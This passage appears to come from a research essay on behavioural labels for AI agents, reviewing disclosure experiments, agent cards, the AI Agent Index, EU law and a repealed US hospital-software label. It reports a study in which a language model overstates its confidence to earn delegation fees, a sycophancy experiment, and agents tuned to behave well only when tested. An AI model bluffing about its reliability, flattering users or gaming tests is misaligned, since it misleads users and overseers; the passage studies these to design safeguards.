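In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias because clients received feedback, could punish bad advisers, or dealt with advisers who had a strong norm of putting clients first. They object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often gave figures outside a range they knew to be correct, whereas a doctor with ties to a drug company can sincerely believe in the drug. Cain is defending his own earlier findings,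 but the objection is sound for human advisers.

Feedback and punishment are more practical for AI agents than for doctors. Testers can give an agent the same choice a thousand times and change one detail, but they can't test in this way whether a consulting fee changes how a doctor treats a patient. A company therefore can't as easily defend a particular choice by saying it might have been an honest judgement.

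An agent that makes the choice itself also has no need to exaggerate, because the user has no advice to discount. Moral licensing is a more plausible danger, because it could affect the people who build the agent. If the label already shows that the agent gives away 40% of the gain from a deal, they may feel less obliged to make it bargain better for Nadia.

### One safe profile, or several

Even honest companies could undo much of a risk label's benefit by making their agents alike. Readers may assume that less risk is better, and customers are more likely to complain about money an agent lost than about gains it passed up. Both would encourage every company to sell a cautious agent. Suppose three companies sell agents that take a sure 33, 40 and 47 in place of the usual gamble, and users' own figures are spread evenly between 30 and 50.

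| What happens | Average gap between user and agent |
|---|---|
| No labels, and users pick an agent at random | 6.6 |
| Accurate labels, and each user picks the closest agent | 1.7 |
| Accurate labels, but all three companies move to 33 | 7.5 |

In the last case every label is true, but users who keep delegating get agents that suit them less well than they would without labels. Users who notice the mismatch can still make the choice themselves, but they can no longer find an agent that suits them. Some newer models have already converged on risk neutrality without labels, but a label could give companies a commercial reason to converge on caution instead.

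Disclosure could also have the opposite effect. A company that sees customers leave because its agent is too cautious could sell cautious, moderate and bold versions. Retraining an agent costs far less than changing a cereal recipe, at least for small models. If one company offered all three versions in the example, it could match its users' preferences as well as three separate companies could.

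The default would matter a lot, because the cookie studies suggest that most people accept whatever a company has already selected. A choice of three profiles might therefore change little for those who never open the menu. Each profile would also need its own figures, because one company might call a profile "balanced" that another would call "bold". The label should describe the default profile, since a company could otherwise submit an attractive version for testing and sell a different one.

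### Testers, surprise re-tests and fines

Independent testing would prevent a company from making up its figures or leaving out the bad ones. Erlei and colleagues conclude from research on restaurants, health care and consumer goods that outside verification and compulsory disclosure can partly discipline sellers when buyers struggle to judge quality. But the testers must not depend financially on the companies they test. Cain recalls that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose errors that overstated the company's profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. A levy on all AI companies could pay for testing without letting each company choose its own tester.

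Random re-tests could help prevent sellers from building agents that behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Testers could open ordinary customer accounts and hide the test in everyday tasks, so that neither the company nor the agent can identify them. Re-tests would also catch updates that the company failed to announce. They would cost more than a single laboratory test and would need many tasks, because one cautious booking proves little about an agent whose choices vary.

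Whether fines deter cheating depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose cheating on the test is worth 2 million euros a year, and each surprise re-test has a 20% chance of exposing it. With one re-test a year, the fine must exceed 10 million euros to make cheating unprofitable on average. With four independent re-tests, the chance of exposure rises to about 59%, and a fine of about 3.4 million euros is enough. If the company knows the test dates and can prepare, the chance of exposure may be close to zero, and even a very large fine will do little to deter it.

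A regulator should fine companies only for the difference between the label and the agent's behaviour. Fining boldness itself would drive every company toward the same cautious agent. The regulator should also allow for chance, because an honest company's agent will sometimes stray outside its range. Companies could abuse that allowance by printing a range so wide that no re-test could contradict it, such as "a sure 25 to 55". But every buyer would see how wide the range was, and a competitor with a steadier agent would have good reason to point it out.

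## Experiments on disclosures about AI systems

Researchers have run experiments that disclosed AI systems' accuracy, objectives, flaws and certificates. They do not appear to have published any in which people saw an AI agent's measured risk attitude or time preference before deciding whether to delegate to it. In the experiment that comes closest to testing a behavioural label, the disclosure helped people choose better systems but did not make them delegate less.

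### Accuracy scores in a market with bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei and colleagues had 330 people decide whether ten skin photographs showed signs of cancer, whether to approve ten loans, and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each of the 30 decisions, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they immediately learned whether the answer was right. Each right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

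Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, participants also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems had high scores too, like an AI that does well on a benchmark and badly in use. Under full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which exposed the bad systems with high scores. Only 30 people received full disclosure, all in the group with nine bad systems.

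Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people deciding alone would be right about 55% of the time. The second and third columns of the table follow from the design, and the last two show what participants did. The delegation rates include both people who saw scores and people who did not.

| Bad systems | Random system is right | Random high-scoring system is right | Decisions delegated | Extra right answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
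|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Seeing the scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated, although with groups of 50 the experiment could have missed a moderate change. The gains came from avoiding bad systems. The scores did not help people judge when to delegate, because participants who were more accurate than the available systems were no more likely to decide for themselves when they saw the scores.

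Under full disclosure, people delegated 57.7% of decisions, compared with a third among others when nine systems were bad. Everyone under full disclosure could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, so making the remaining decisions themselves cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons people didn't delegate more.

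### What this means for a behavioural label

These results support a label for choosing between agents more than one for reducing delegation. Choosing better agents can still reduce over-delegation, even if people delegate just as often. With six bad systems, a person deciding alone is right more often than a system picked at random but less often than a high-scoring one, so delegating to a random system is a mistake on average and delegating to a high-scoring one is not. People in these groups delegated 48 of every 100 decisions. Compared with deciding alone, they would get about five fewer decisions right per 100 if they picked systems at random, and about five more if they always picked high scorers.

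In the groups with nine bad systems, the scores did not clearly lead participants to keep decisions for themselves. Even a high-scoring system in these groups was right only a third of the time, so participants should have stopped delegating, but they still delegated about a third of their decisions. Nadia would be in a similar position if every agent on offer were too bold for her.

A disposition is also harder to use than an accuracy score, because the best value differs from person to person. The good and bad systems in the experiment were 75 percentage points apart, while the newest models differ little in risk attitude. Participants also got immediate feedback, which Nadia would rarely get. They still overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their guesses hardly improved.

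Information about an agent's disposition may be easier to act on than an accuracy score in one respect. To use an accuracy score of 65%, people must know how often they would be right themselves, and few know how well they spot fake hotel reviews. Nadia is more likely to know what she wants done with her airline points, so a line on the label about how the agent handles them could give her a clear reason to make that choice herself.

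### What people would pay for a privacy label

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a label that people could buy. Their 610 participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI had personalized with their data. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a comparison group, a lottery imposed the same cost with the same odds, and no data leaked.

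At odds of 30%, the extra cost averages 9 coins, which still leaves the personalized basket 6 coins better on average. About half of participants chose it, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the odds were vague, 56% chose it in the lottery version, compared with 42% when a leak would expose their risk, time and social preferences, and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. The difference between 42% and 34% could be due to chance.

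Vague odds did not deter people in the lottery version, which is encouraging for a label that shows a range such as "a sure 33 to 40". The results for leaks are less encouraging. An agent must collect Nadia's answer before it can show her how far its risk attitude is from hers, and a seller who obtained that answer could use it against her. A company that asks for such answers should say exactly what happens to them.

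Participants could then bid up to 30 coins for a label guaranteeing that no leak would occur in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price, so people had a reason to bid what the label was worth to them. The label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and people who had not used it bid 13.6. The researchers had expected users to bid less, because users had already accepted the risk of a leak.

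These bids suggest that people will pay for certainty, but they are weaker evidence of demand for privacy labels. People bid about as much to avoid the lottery, where no privacy was at stake, and careless bids between 0 and 30 would also average about 15. The label also guaranteed protection from a loss, whereas a behavioural label only gives Nadia information, which benefits her only if she acts on it.

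### Disclosing what an AI values

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) is the nearest test of a fairness line. Erlei set up markets for expert services in which each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. The experts chose the treatment and its price. A costly treatment fixed either problem and a cheap one fixed only small problems, so a dishonest expert could charge for the costly treatment and provide the cheap one. Customers who approached an expert had to accept the result.

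In some markets, human experts could let a language model make these decisions and could choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were self-interest and efficiency (the largest total gain for both sides). When customers could see the objective before picking an expert, they favoured models whose objectives took other people into account. Self-interested models and human experts lost business, and these markets worked better than those with human experts alone. The improvement disappeared when customers could not see the objectives.

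People can therefore use a statement of an AI's social preferences to decide whom to trust. But the objective was an instruction to the model, not a tendency that testers had measured. The models also worked for the seller, and every customer wants an honest seller. When Nadia's agent is generous in a negotiation, she gets a worse deal, so she may not react to a fairness line the way these customers reacted to the objectives.

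*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a response closer to the one a label should produce. People relied less on an AI's writing suggestions after seeing its values, and reliance was lower among those whose own values were further from the AI's. However, reliance fell most among people who had no way to compare their values with the AI's, so some of the effect may have been general wariness. More explicit comparisons were associated with more trust, so putting Nadia's answer beside the agent's could make her more willing to delegate, which would be right only if the two answers were close.

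The wording of a fairness line matters too. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people chose one of five agents to contribute to a shared fund for them. The agents ranged from one that never contributed to one that always gave generously. The researchers identified them only by letters and never described their behaviour as fair or unfair. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that groups using agents in this kind of game reached their goal more often, but that most participants would have preferred to play for themselves, perhaps because the agents' choices left some people much better off than others.

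### Warnings about an AI's behaviour

Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about this tendency protects people. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation.

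A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A second banner, which added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 of a standard deviation and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15, both small effects. But it did not reliably change how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends. A third version, which also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, was no more effective.

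Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection. This is less discouraging for a behavioural label, because Nadia would read the label before delegating. The relevant finding is therefore that people became less willing to use the chatbot again, but the drop was small and reflects only what they said they intended to do. The result is more worrying for agents that advise their users, because Nadia could read that an agent is bold and still be convinced by its argument for a risky portfolio.

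*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that warning writers about a specific AI tendency had no reliable effect. In the study, 669 writers compared their own paragraphs with AI versions. Some had to dismiss a pop-up warning, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", before editing the AI's text and again before choosing a version. Without a warning, writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 58% of the time, and none of the warnings significantly changed either figure. Not knowing the AI's tendencies probably doesn't explain why these writers chose its text. If people delegate to agents for similar reasons, such as liking the result or wanting to save effort, a label will not change much.

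Warnings may work better when they include a specific action to take. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". These are opinions about wording, and people may still ignore wording they like. But it would be easy to add "check the connection time before you pay" to the risk line of a travel agent's label.

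### Certificates, accuracy and expressed uncertainty

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros and to decide how much to let an adviser invest. One group read nothing about the quality of the automated adviser. Another read that TÜV, an inspection body known for checking cars, had certified it. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it would take clients' risk preferences into account. A fourth had a certified human adviser.

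| Adviser | Average amount invested | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Feeling of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 51,700 euros | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | 54,500 euros | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 56,000 euros | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 59,700 euros | 3.27 | 3.25 |

The differences among the three AI groups in trust and the amounts invested could easily be due to chance. But the experiment does not rule out a useful effect on investment. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the proof could have lowered the average investment by as much as 3,000 euros or raised it by as much as 12,000. The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better, although the text contained little about how the adviser worked. A label could likewise leave Nadia feeling well informed without helping her predict what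 the agent will do.

Disclosing a model's accuracy or uncertainty has mixed effects. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted its predictions about speed dating, and a confidence score helped people match their trust to a model's reliability when estimating house prices. But the influence of people's beliefs about accuracy may depend on the task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, these beliefs affected delegation less in travel tasks than in grammar tasks.

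Language models can also express uncertainty in words or by highlighting doubtful passages. Recent studies reviewed in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that only some of these methods help people rely on a model when they should. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim, and explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions.

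### Agents that gain from sounding confident

Expressed uncertainty is useful only if the agent reports it honestly. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user can pay the fee or do the task herself, which always works but takes effort worth more than the fee. She sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

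The researchers prove that an agent that cares only about its fees will not report honestly in this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report. The agent could then bluff without harming its reputation.

How often the agent bluffs depends on how much it values future fees. Suppose it has a 15% chance of completing a hard task, and one failure would cost it the user's next fee. A bluff earns today's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent will therefore bluff on every hard task if it values today's fee at more than 85% of the next one. If it values today's fee at less than that, it will still bluff on some hard tasks.

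Arghal and colleagues put a real language model in the agent's position in the game and told it the true odds of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. In another test, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering multiple-choice maths questions correctly. When the researchers asked for its confidence directly, the model gave an average of 82%, and 73% of its answers were right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it.

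Arghal and colleagues calculate that the bluffing measured in the first test would eliminate 68% of what a trusting user could gain from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because confident reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. These losses come from a mathematical model of the user. The language model also had an explicit fee to earn, and a real shopping agent may have no such incentive, although training on users' approval could create a similar one.

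The same incentive could distort how an agent describes its own dispositions. An agent that gains from being chosen has a reason to say yes if Nadia asks whether it is careful with money. That is another reason for outside testers to supply the label's figures. The app should also display them separately from the conversation so that the agent can't reword them.

### When a label raises trust

A label could also backfire by making people trust agents more and delegate choices they should make themselves. Many people see labels as a way to build trust. A participant in *Building Trust* said that making people more aware of medical AI means "you're promoting trust". In *Design Transparency Labels*, Graziosi and Passarella propose notices about features, such as autoplay, that keep people using an app. They argue that these notices would earn companies "trust capital" and help them retain users.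 A company might welcome a behavioural label for the same reason, even if its agent didn't suit the people reading the label.

More trust helps people who delegate too little and harms those who delegate too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), higher trust correlated with accepting wrong AI advice (0.50 to 0.78 across the tasks), and lower trust correlated with rejecting good advice (0.74 to 0.90 in absolute value).

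*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that information can make people rely on an AI more, whether its advice is good or bad. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the advice alone, they followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 61.8% of cases. When they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input, the figure rose to 66.9%. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they followed the AI more often, which improved their results because it was usually right. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same change would have made their decisions worse.

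Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some people took a disclaimer about possible errors as a sign of the AI's honesty, but the study had 52 participants and this finding comes from their written comments. The certificate and the mathematical proof did not raise trust in the robo-adviser, and the warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot. In the privacy experiment, 80% of people who bought the label used the AI in the second round, compared with 43% of the others. The buyers had good reason to use it, since the label removed the danger of a leak, and some were probably keener on the AI from the start.

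The risk of over-delegation is probably greatest when a label shows that an agent is close to its user, or when people notice the label without reading the figures. Suppose delegating to an agent would be right for 60 of 100 people and a mistake for the other 40, and half of each group delegate without a label. Twenty people then delegate when they shouldn't. If the label's mere presence raises delegation by ten percentage points in both groups, that number rises to 24. To bring it back to 20, the figures on the label would have to lead one in six of those 24 to make the choice themselves, a larger effect than the payday lender's table of fees had on borrowing. The label could still do more good than harm, because six more of the 60 would also delegate.

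A trial could separate the effect of the figures from the effect of having a label at all. Some participants would see the full label, some no label, and some an empty label with the words "behaviour tested" but no figures. If people the agent didn't suit delegated to it more often with the empty label than with no label, the designers would know that the label's appearance was causing harm. They could then try a plainer format without a seal or a reassuring colour.

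## What documentation of AI agents covers today

Companies already publish several kinds of documents about their AI systems, so a behavioural label could begin as a few extra lines in one of them. None of the standard formats currently includes risk attitude, time preference or fairness tendency, and the laws that mandate documentation require other information.

### Cards for models, systems and agents

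The oldest of these documents is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model's developer writes it, mainly for other developers and researchers, and states what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. This suited the models of the time, most of which classified or predicted things for people who then decided what to do.

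OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some other developers now publish system cards, which are long safety reports on a new model or product. Their main readers are researchers, officials and business customers. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), these reports concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse and how far a system can act by itself. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, covers "fairness", but in safety testing that word usually means treating social groups alike, not how an agent would divide the gain from a car sale. "Risk" likewise usually means danger to the public rather than how cautious an agent is with someone's money.

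An agent card is a small file that describes an AI agent to other software. Companies can publish one under Agent2Agent (A2A), a set of technical rules that lets agents from different companies work together. The card lists the agent's name, web address, skills and login methods so that another agent can decide whether to send it a task. It might state that an agent books flights, but the format has no standard field for the shortest connection the agent will accept. Only six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined support A2A, and all six are business products.

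### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues carried out the most detailed survey of what companies publish about their agents. From 95 candidates, they chose 30 general-purpose agents that were widely used or came from important companies. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using public information as of December 31, 2025, but did not test how any agent behaved. They published the results in February 2026.

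The researchers found nothing to enter in 227 of the 1,350 boxes, or 17%. In the eight fields on safety, testing and impact, 56% of the boxes were empty, compared with 8% elsewhere. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about testing by outsiders. Companies may keep test results private, so an empty box doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, but buyers can't use private results.

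Four agents from three developers had their own safety documents: ChatGPT Agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google. The true count may be lower. The entry for Claude Code relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the agent can run on, and another passage of the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. The distinction matters for a behavioural label because a model's card doesn't describe the finished agent.

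The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied at all, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. This suggests that a voluntary questionnaire about dispositions would go mostly unanswered. It is weak evidence of secrecy, because the four weeks ran from December 12 to January 11, over the holidays.

None of the 45 fields covers risk attitude, patience or fairness in dividing gains. One field records "what types of risks were evaluated", but "risks" there means dangers such as misuse. Some companies may still publish figures for these dispositions, because the researchers recorded only information that fit their fields. But they revised the fields with outside experts, so specialists evidently don't yet expect an agent's documentation to include dispositions.

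### When an agent asks before acting

Current documents come closest to describing an agent's disposition when they state when it must ask permission. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, while Perplexity's Comet runs on its own once started. By default, Claude Code can only read files and needs permission to edit them or run commands.

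Some developers also publish specifications of how they want their models to behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take special care over destructive actions and notes that the moment just before one is usually the best time to pause for a person's approval. The constitution describes Anthropic's aims rather than Claude's measured behaviour. Although this guidance resembles an instruction to avoid risk, Nadia could not use it to predict which of two ordinary portfolios Claude would pick.

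An approval rule determines which choices an agent must bring to the user, but the agent's disposition still shapes what it proposes. Suppose Nadia's agent compares 60 flights to Lisbon and asks her to approve one with a 45-minute connection. She can refuse it, but she doesn't see the other 59 because the agent has already ruled them out based on its attitude to risk. If she doesn't know that 45 minutes is tight at that airport, she will probably approve.

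Approval rules would still be worth adding to the label. A tester can check fairly easily whether an agent asks before it pays, and the answer is much the same for every user. A line such as "asks you before paying or sending a message" would also address the concern of students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, who mostly regretted agents acting without showing them first.

### What European law requires

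The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. It places fewer on the deployer, an organization that uses the system in its work. Two of the Act's articles cover informing people about a system.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions for high-risk systems | Provider informs deployer | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
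| Article 50, notice that one is dealing with an AI | Provider informs the person | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 50(2), marking of AI-generated content | Provider marks the content for software to detect | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale |

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the later dates come from an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for listed high-risk uses, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for products. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time for marking content does not apply to Article 50's other duties.

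Article 13 requires instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. It doesn't mention risk attitude, time preference or fairness tendency, although a provider could describe them under characteristics and limitations. Its scope is a bigger obstacle, because it covers only high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include AI that assesses whether someone can repay a loan, but the Act's list doesn't include shopping, booking travel or investing a customer's savings. A bank would therefore receive instructions for the system that judges Nadia's loan application, but probably not for the agent that invests her 20,000 euros.

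Even for a high-risk system, the instructions go to the deployer, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so Nadia would never receive them. The duty also doesn't cover some older systems. Orrick explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the rules start to apply. It isn't obvious whether new standing instructions would count as a substantial modification, even if they made an agent much bolder.

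Article 50 does reach ordinary people, but only with the simple notice that they are dealing with an AI.

### The American label for hospital software

The closest thing to a compulsory AI label is an American rule for hospital software, which the government is about to abolish. The rule is part of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) programme for certifying electronic health records. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to The National Law Review.

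The facts developers must disclose include who developed the tool, who paid for it, what it is for, what it should not be used for and what data trained it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers must give these facts in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

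A medical alert can also have something like a risk attitude. Setting an alert to sound when the chance of sepsis reaches 10% implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm (90/10). Setting it to sound at 40% implies that a missed case is only 1.5 times as bad (60/40). Two tools could predict sepsis equally well but have different thresholds, so a hospital could not choose between them on accuracy alone. The right threshold depends partly on how many false alarms a ward can handle.

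In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the label along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 26, 2026, removed only 14 criteria instead of 34 but still abolished the label, effective December 28.

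*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the decision, gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the label while caring for patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the drug and device regulator and for anti-discrimination law. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the label cost.

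Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some argued that it was really for the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, who could later check a tool's performance against the developer's description. If so, ONC was wrong to judge the label by whether clinicians used it. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!", but clinicians who had to ask to see the label were unlikely to consult it during a shift.

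This history gives more reason to doubt long labels behind links than a single line on the screen where a user approves a task. It also suggests that the detailed figures could be useful to organisations as well as individual users. A bank has a purchasing committee that could read them when choosing which investment agent to offer. Nadia has no such committee, but a consumer group or comparison website could read the 18 ranges for her and publish a recommendation.

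Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts and to require them again with every model update. Nadia can't negotiate her contract with the company behind her shopping agent, so she depends more on the law than a hospital does.

The health label will have lasted just under two years, but its repeal doesn't prove that it failed. ONC complained of a lack of evidence that the label helped, rather than evidence that it didn't, and the government was cutting many kinds of rules at the time. Still, a compulsory behavioural label would be open to the same complaint if lawmakers introduced it before anyone had shown that it improved people's choices.

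### Where behavioural figures could go

The system card would be the easiest place to start. Developers already test a model thousands of times before release, and they could add the model's default risk range for investing, travel and shopping to the card, along with the prompt wording and reasoning settings they used. Few consumers would read it, but companies that build agents on the model would know its default behaviour.

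A machine-readable agent card could be more useful to Nadia because her own software could read it. If her phone stored her answer to the gamble, it could compare that answer with each agent's figure and warn her only when the gap was large. The same card could supply data to a comparison website or a public registry of agents, such as the one proposed in the United States. A2A allows companies to add extensions to the card, so the figure would not need a new format, although few consumer agents use A2A so far.

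Publishing the bargaining line this way would let the seller's software read it too. The agent on the sample label would settle at about 8,400 euros for the used car and refuse to pay more than 8,800. A seller who knew this rule, and guessed that Nadia would go up to 9,000, could hold out for 8,800 and take another 400 euros from her. Restricting the line to the user's own software would help, but sellers could still read any label that the public can look up. Risk and time preference are safer to publish, since most of the choices they affect have no opponent.

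The AI Agent Index could add three fields for the dispositions and a fourth for who measured them. Its researchers work only from public documents, so they would probably enter "none found" in almost every new field at first. That would at least make the gap visible to journalists and regulators.

### Who should run the tests

A developer, a deployer or an independent body could measure an agent's dispositions. Here the deployer is the company that offers the agent to the public, such as a bank or travel site, whether or not it built the model.

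| Tester | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, thoroughly and before every release | Doesn't see each deployer's instructions and tools |
| Deployer | The finished agent, with its real instructions | May not know when the developer has updated the model |
| Independent body | The finished agent, as a customer would meet it | Must repeat the work for every agent and may learn of changes late |

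Developers and deployers also profit from a good result, which gives them a reason to game the test. But independent testing alone wouldn't prevent the disposition from changing after the test. Suppose a developer honestly measures its model at a sure 46 on the label's gamble. A bank then builds an investment agent on the model and, in good faith, adds the instruction "protect the customer's capital", which lowers the figure to 36. If Nadia's own figure is 47, the developer's label makes the agent look like a close match, but it is 11 points more cautious than she is.

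Staufer and colleagues found that most agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which other companies equip with tools and instructions. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects an OpenAI model automatically, and business customers create the agent by filling in a template. Those customers can't inspect the model, and they may use the agent in ways HubSpot didn't foresee. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

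Most deployers depend on a few models, so a handful of thorough tests could give them a baseline and reduce the testing each one has to do. Each developer could publish its model's range of results without instructions and with a few standard ones, such as "be careful" and "aim for growth". A deployer would then need only a short check of its finished agent. The basic question that Mikaelson and colleagues used takes 550 trials, or about 3% of the number they put to Claude Opus 5. A bank should ask about investments instead of coin tosses, since its instruction might affect only investment choices. If the result fell outside the developer's range, the bank would have to run the full set of tests.

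The deployer should answer for the final label, because it is the last company to change the agent before Nadia uses it. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the provider's duties. The developer would need a duty to tell deployers about updates and allow time for a new check.

Records of actual use could reveal behaviour that tests before release miss. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The companies that supply the AI are paid partly from the savings on denials,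 so its tendency to withhold approval may reflect their interests as well as the model's caution. The public learned of the figures only because a campaign group sued for the records.

A travel site could keep a similar record of how often customers reject a connection as too tight or too slow. If they rejected three in ten of the agent's proposals, mostly as too tight, the agent would be bolder than its users, regardless of its label. A low rejection rate would be harder to interpret, because many people approve a booking without checking it.

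## Fitting the agent to the user, and duties of loyalty

A travel site that records which connections Nadia rejects could use the record not only to check a label but also to adjust her agent until it proposes connections she accepts. Fitting the agent to its user in this way is the main alternative to the behavioural label. Developers can already retrain a small model toward a chosen attitude to risk, at least on simple portfolio questions. If Nadia's agent matched her own attitude to risk, she would gain little from reading a label that described it.

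A label helps users only if it changes what they do, but fitting the agent to them can also help those who delegate out of habit or to avoid blame, because it makes the agent's choice worth more to them. In the earlier example, Nadia prefers portfolio A and the agent picks portfolio B. A label that persuades her to choose for herself leaves her about 150 euros a year better off. An agent that picks A leaves her about 350 euros a year better off, because she also saves the effort of choosing.

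### A copy of the user or a standard tool

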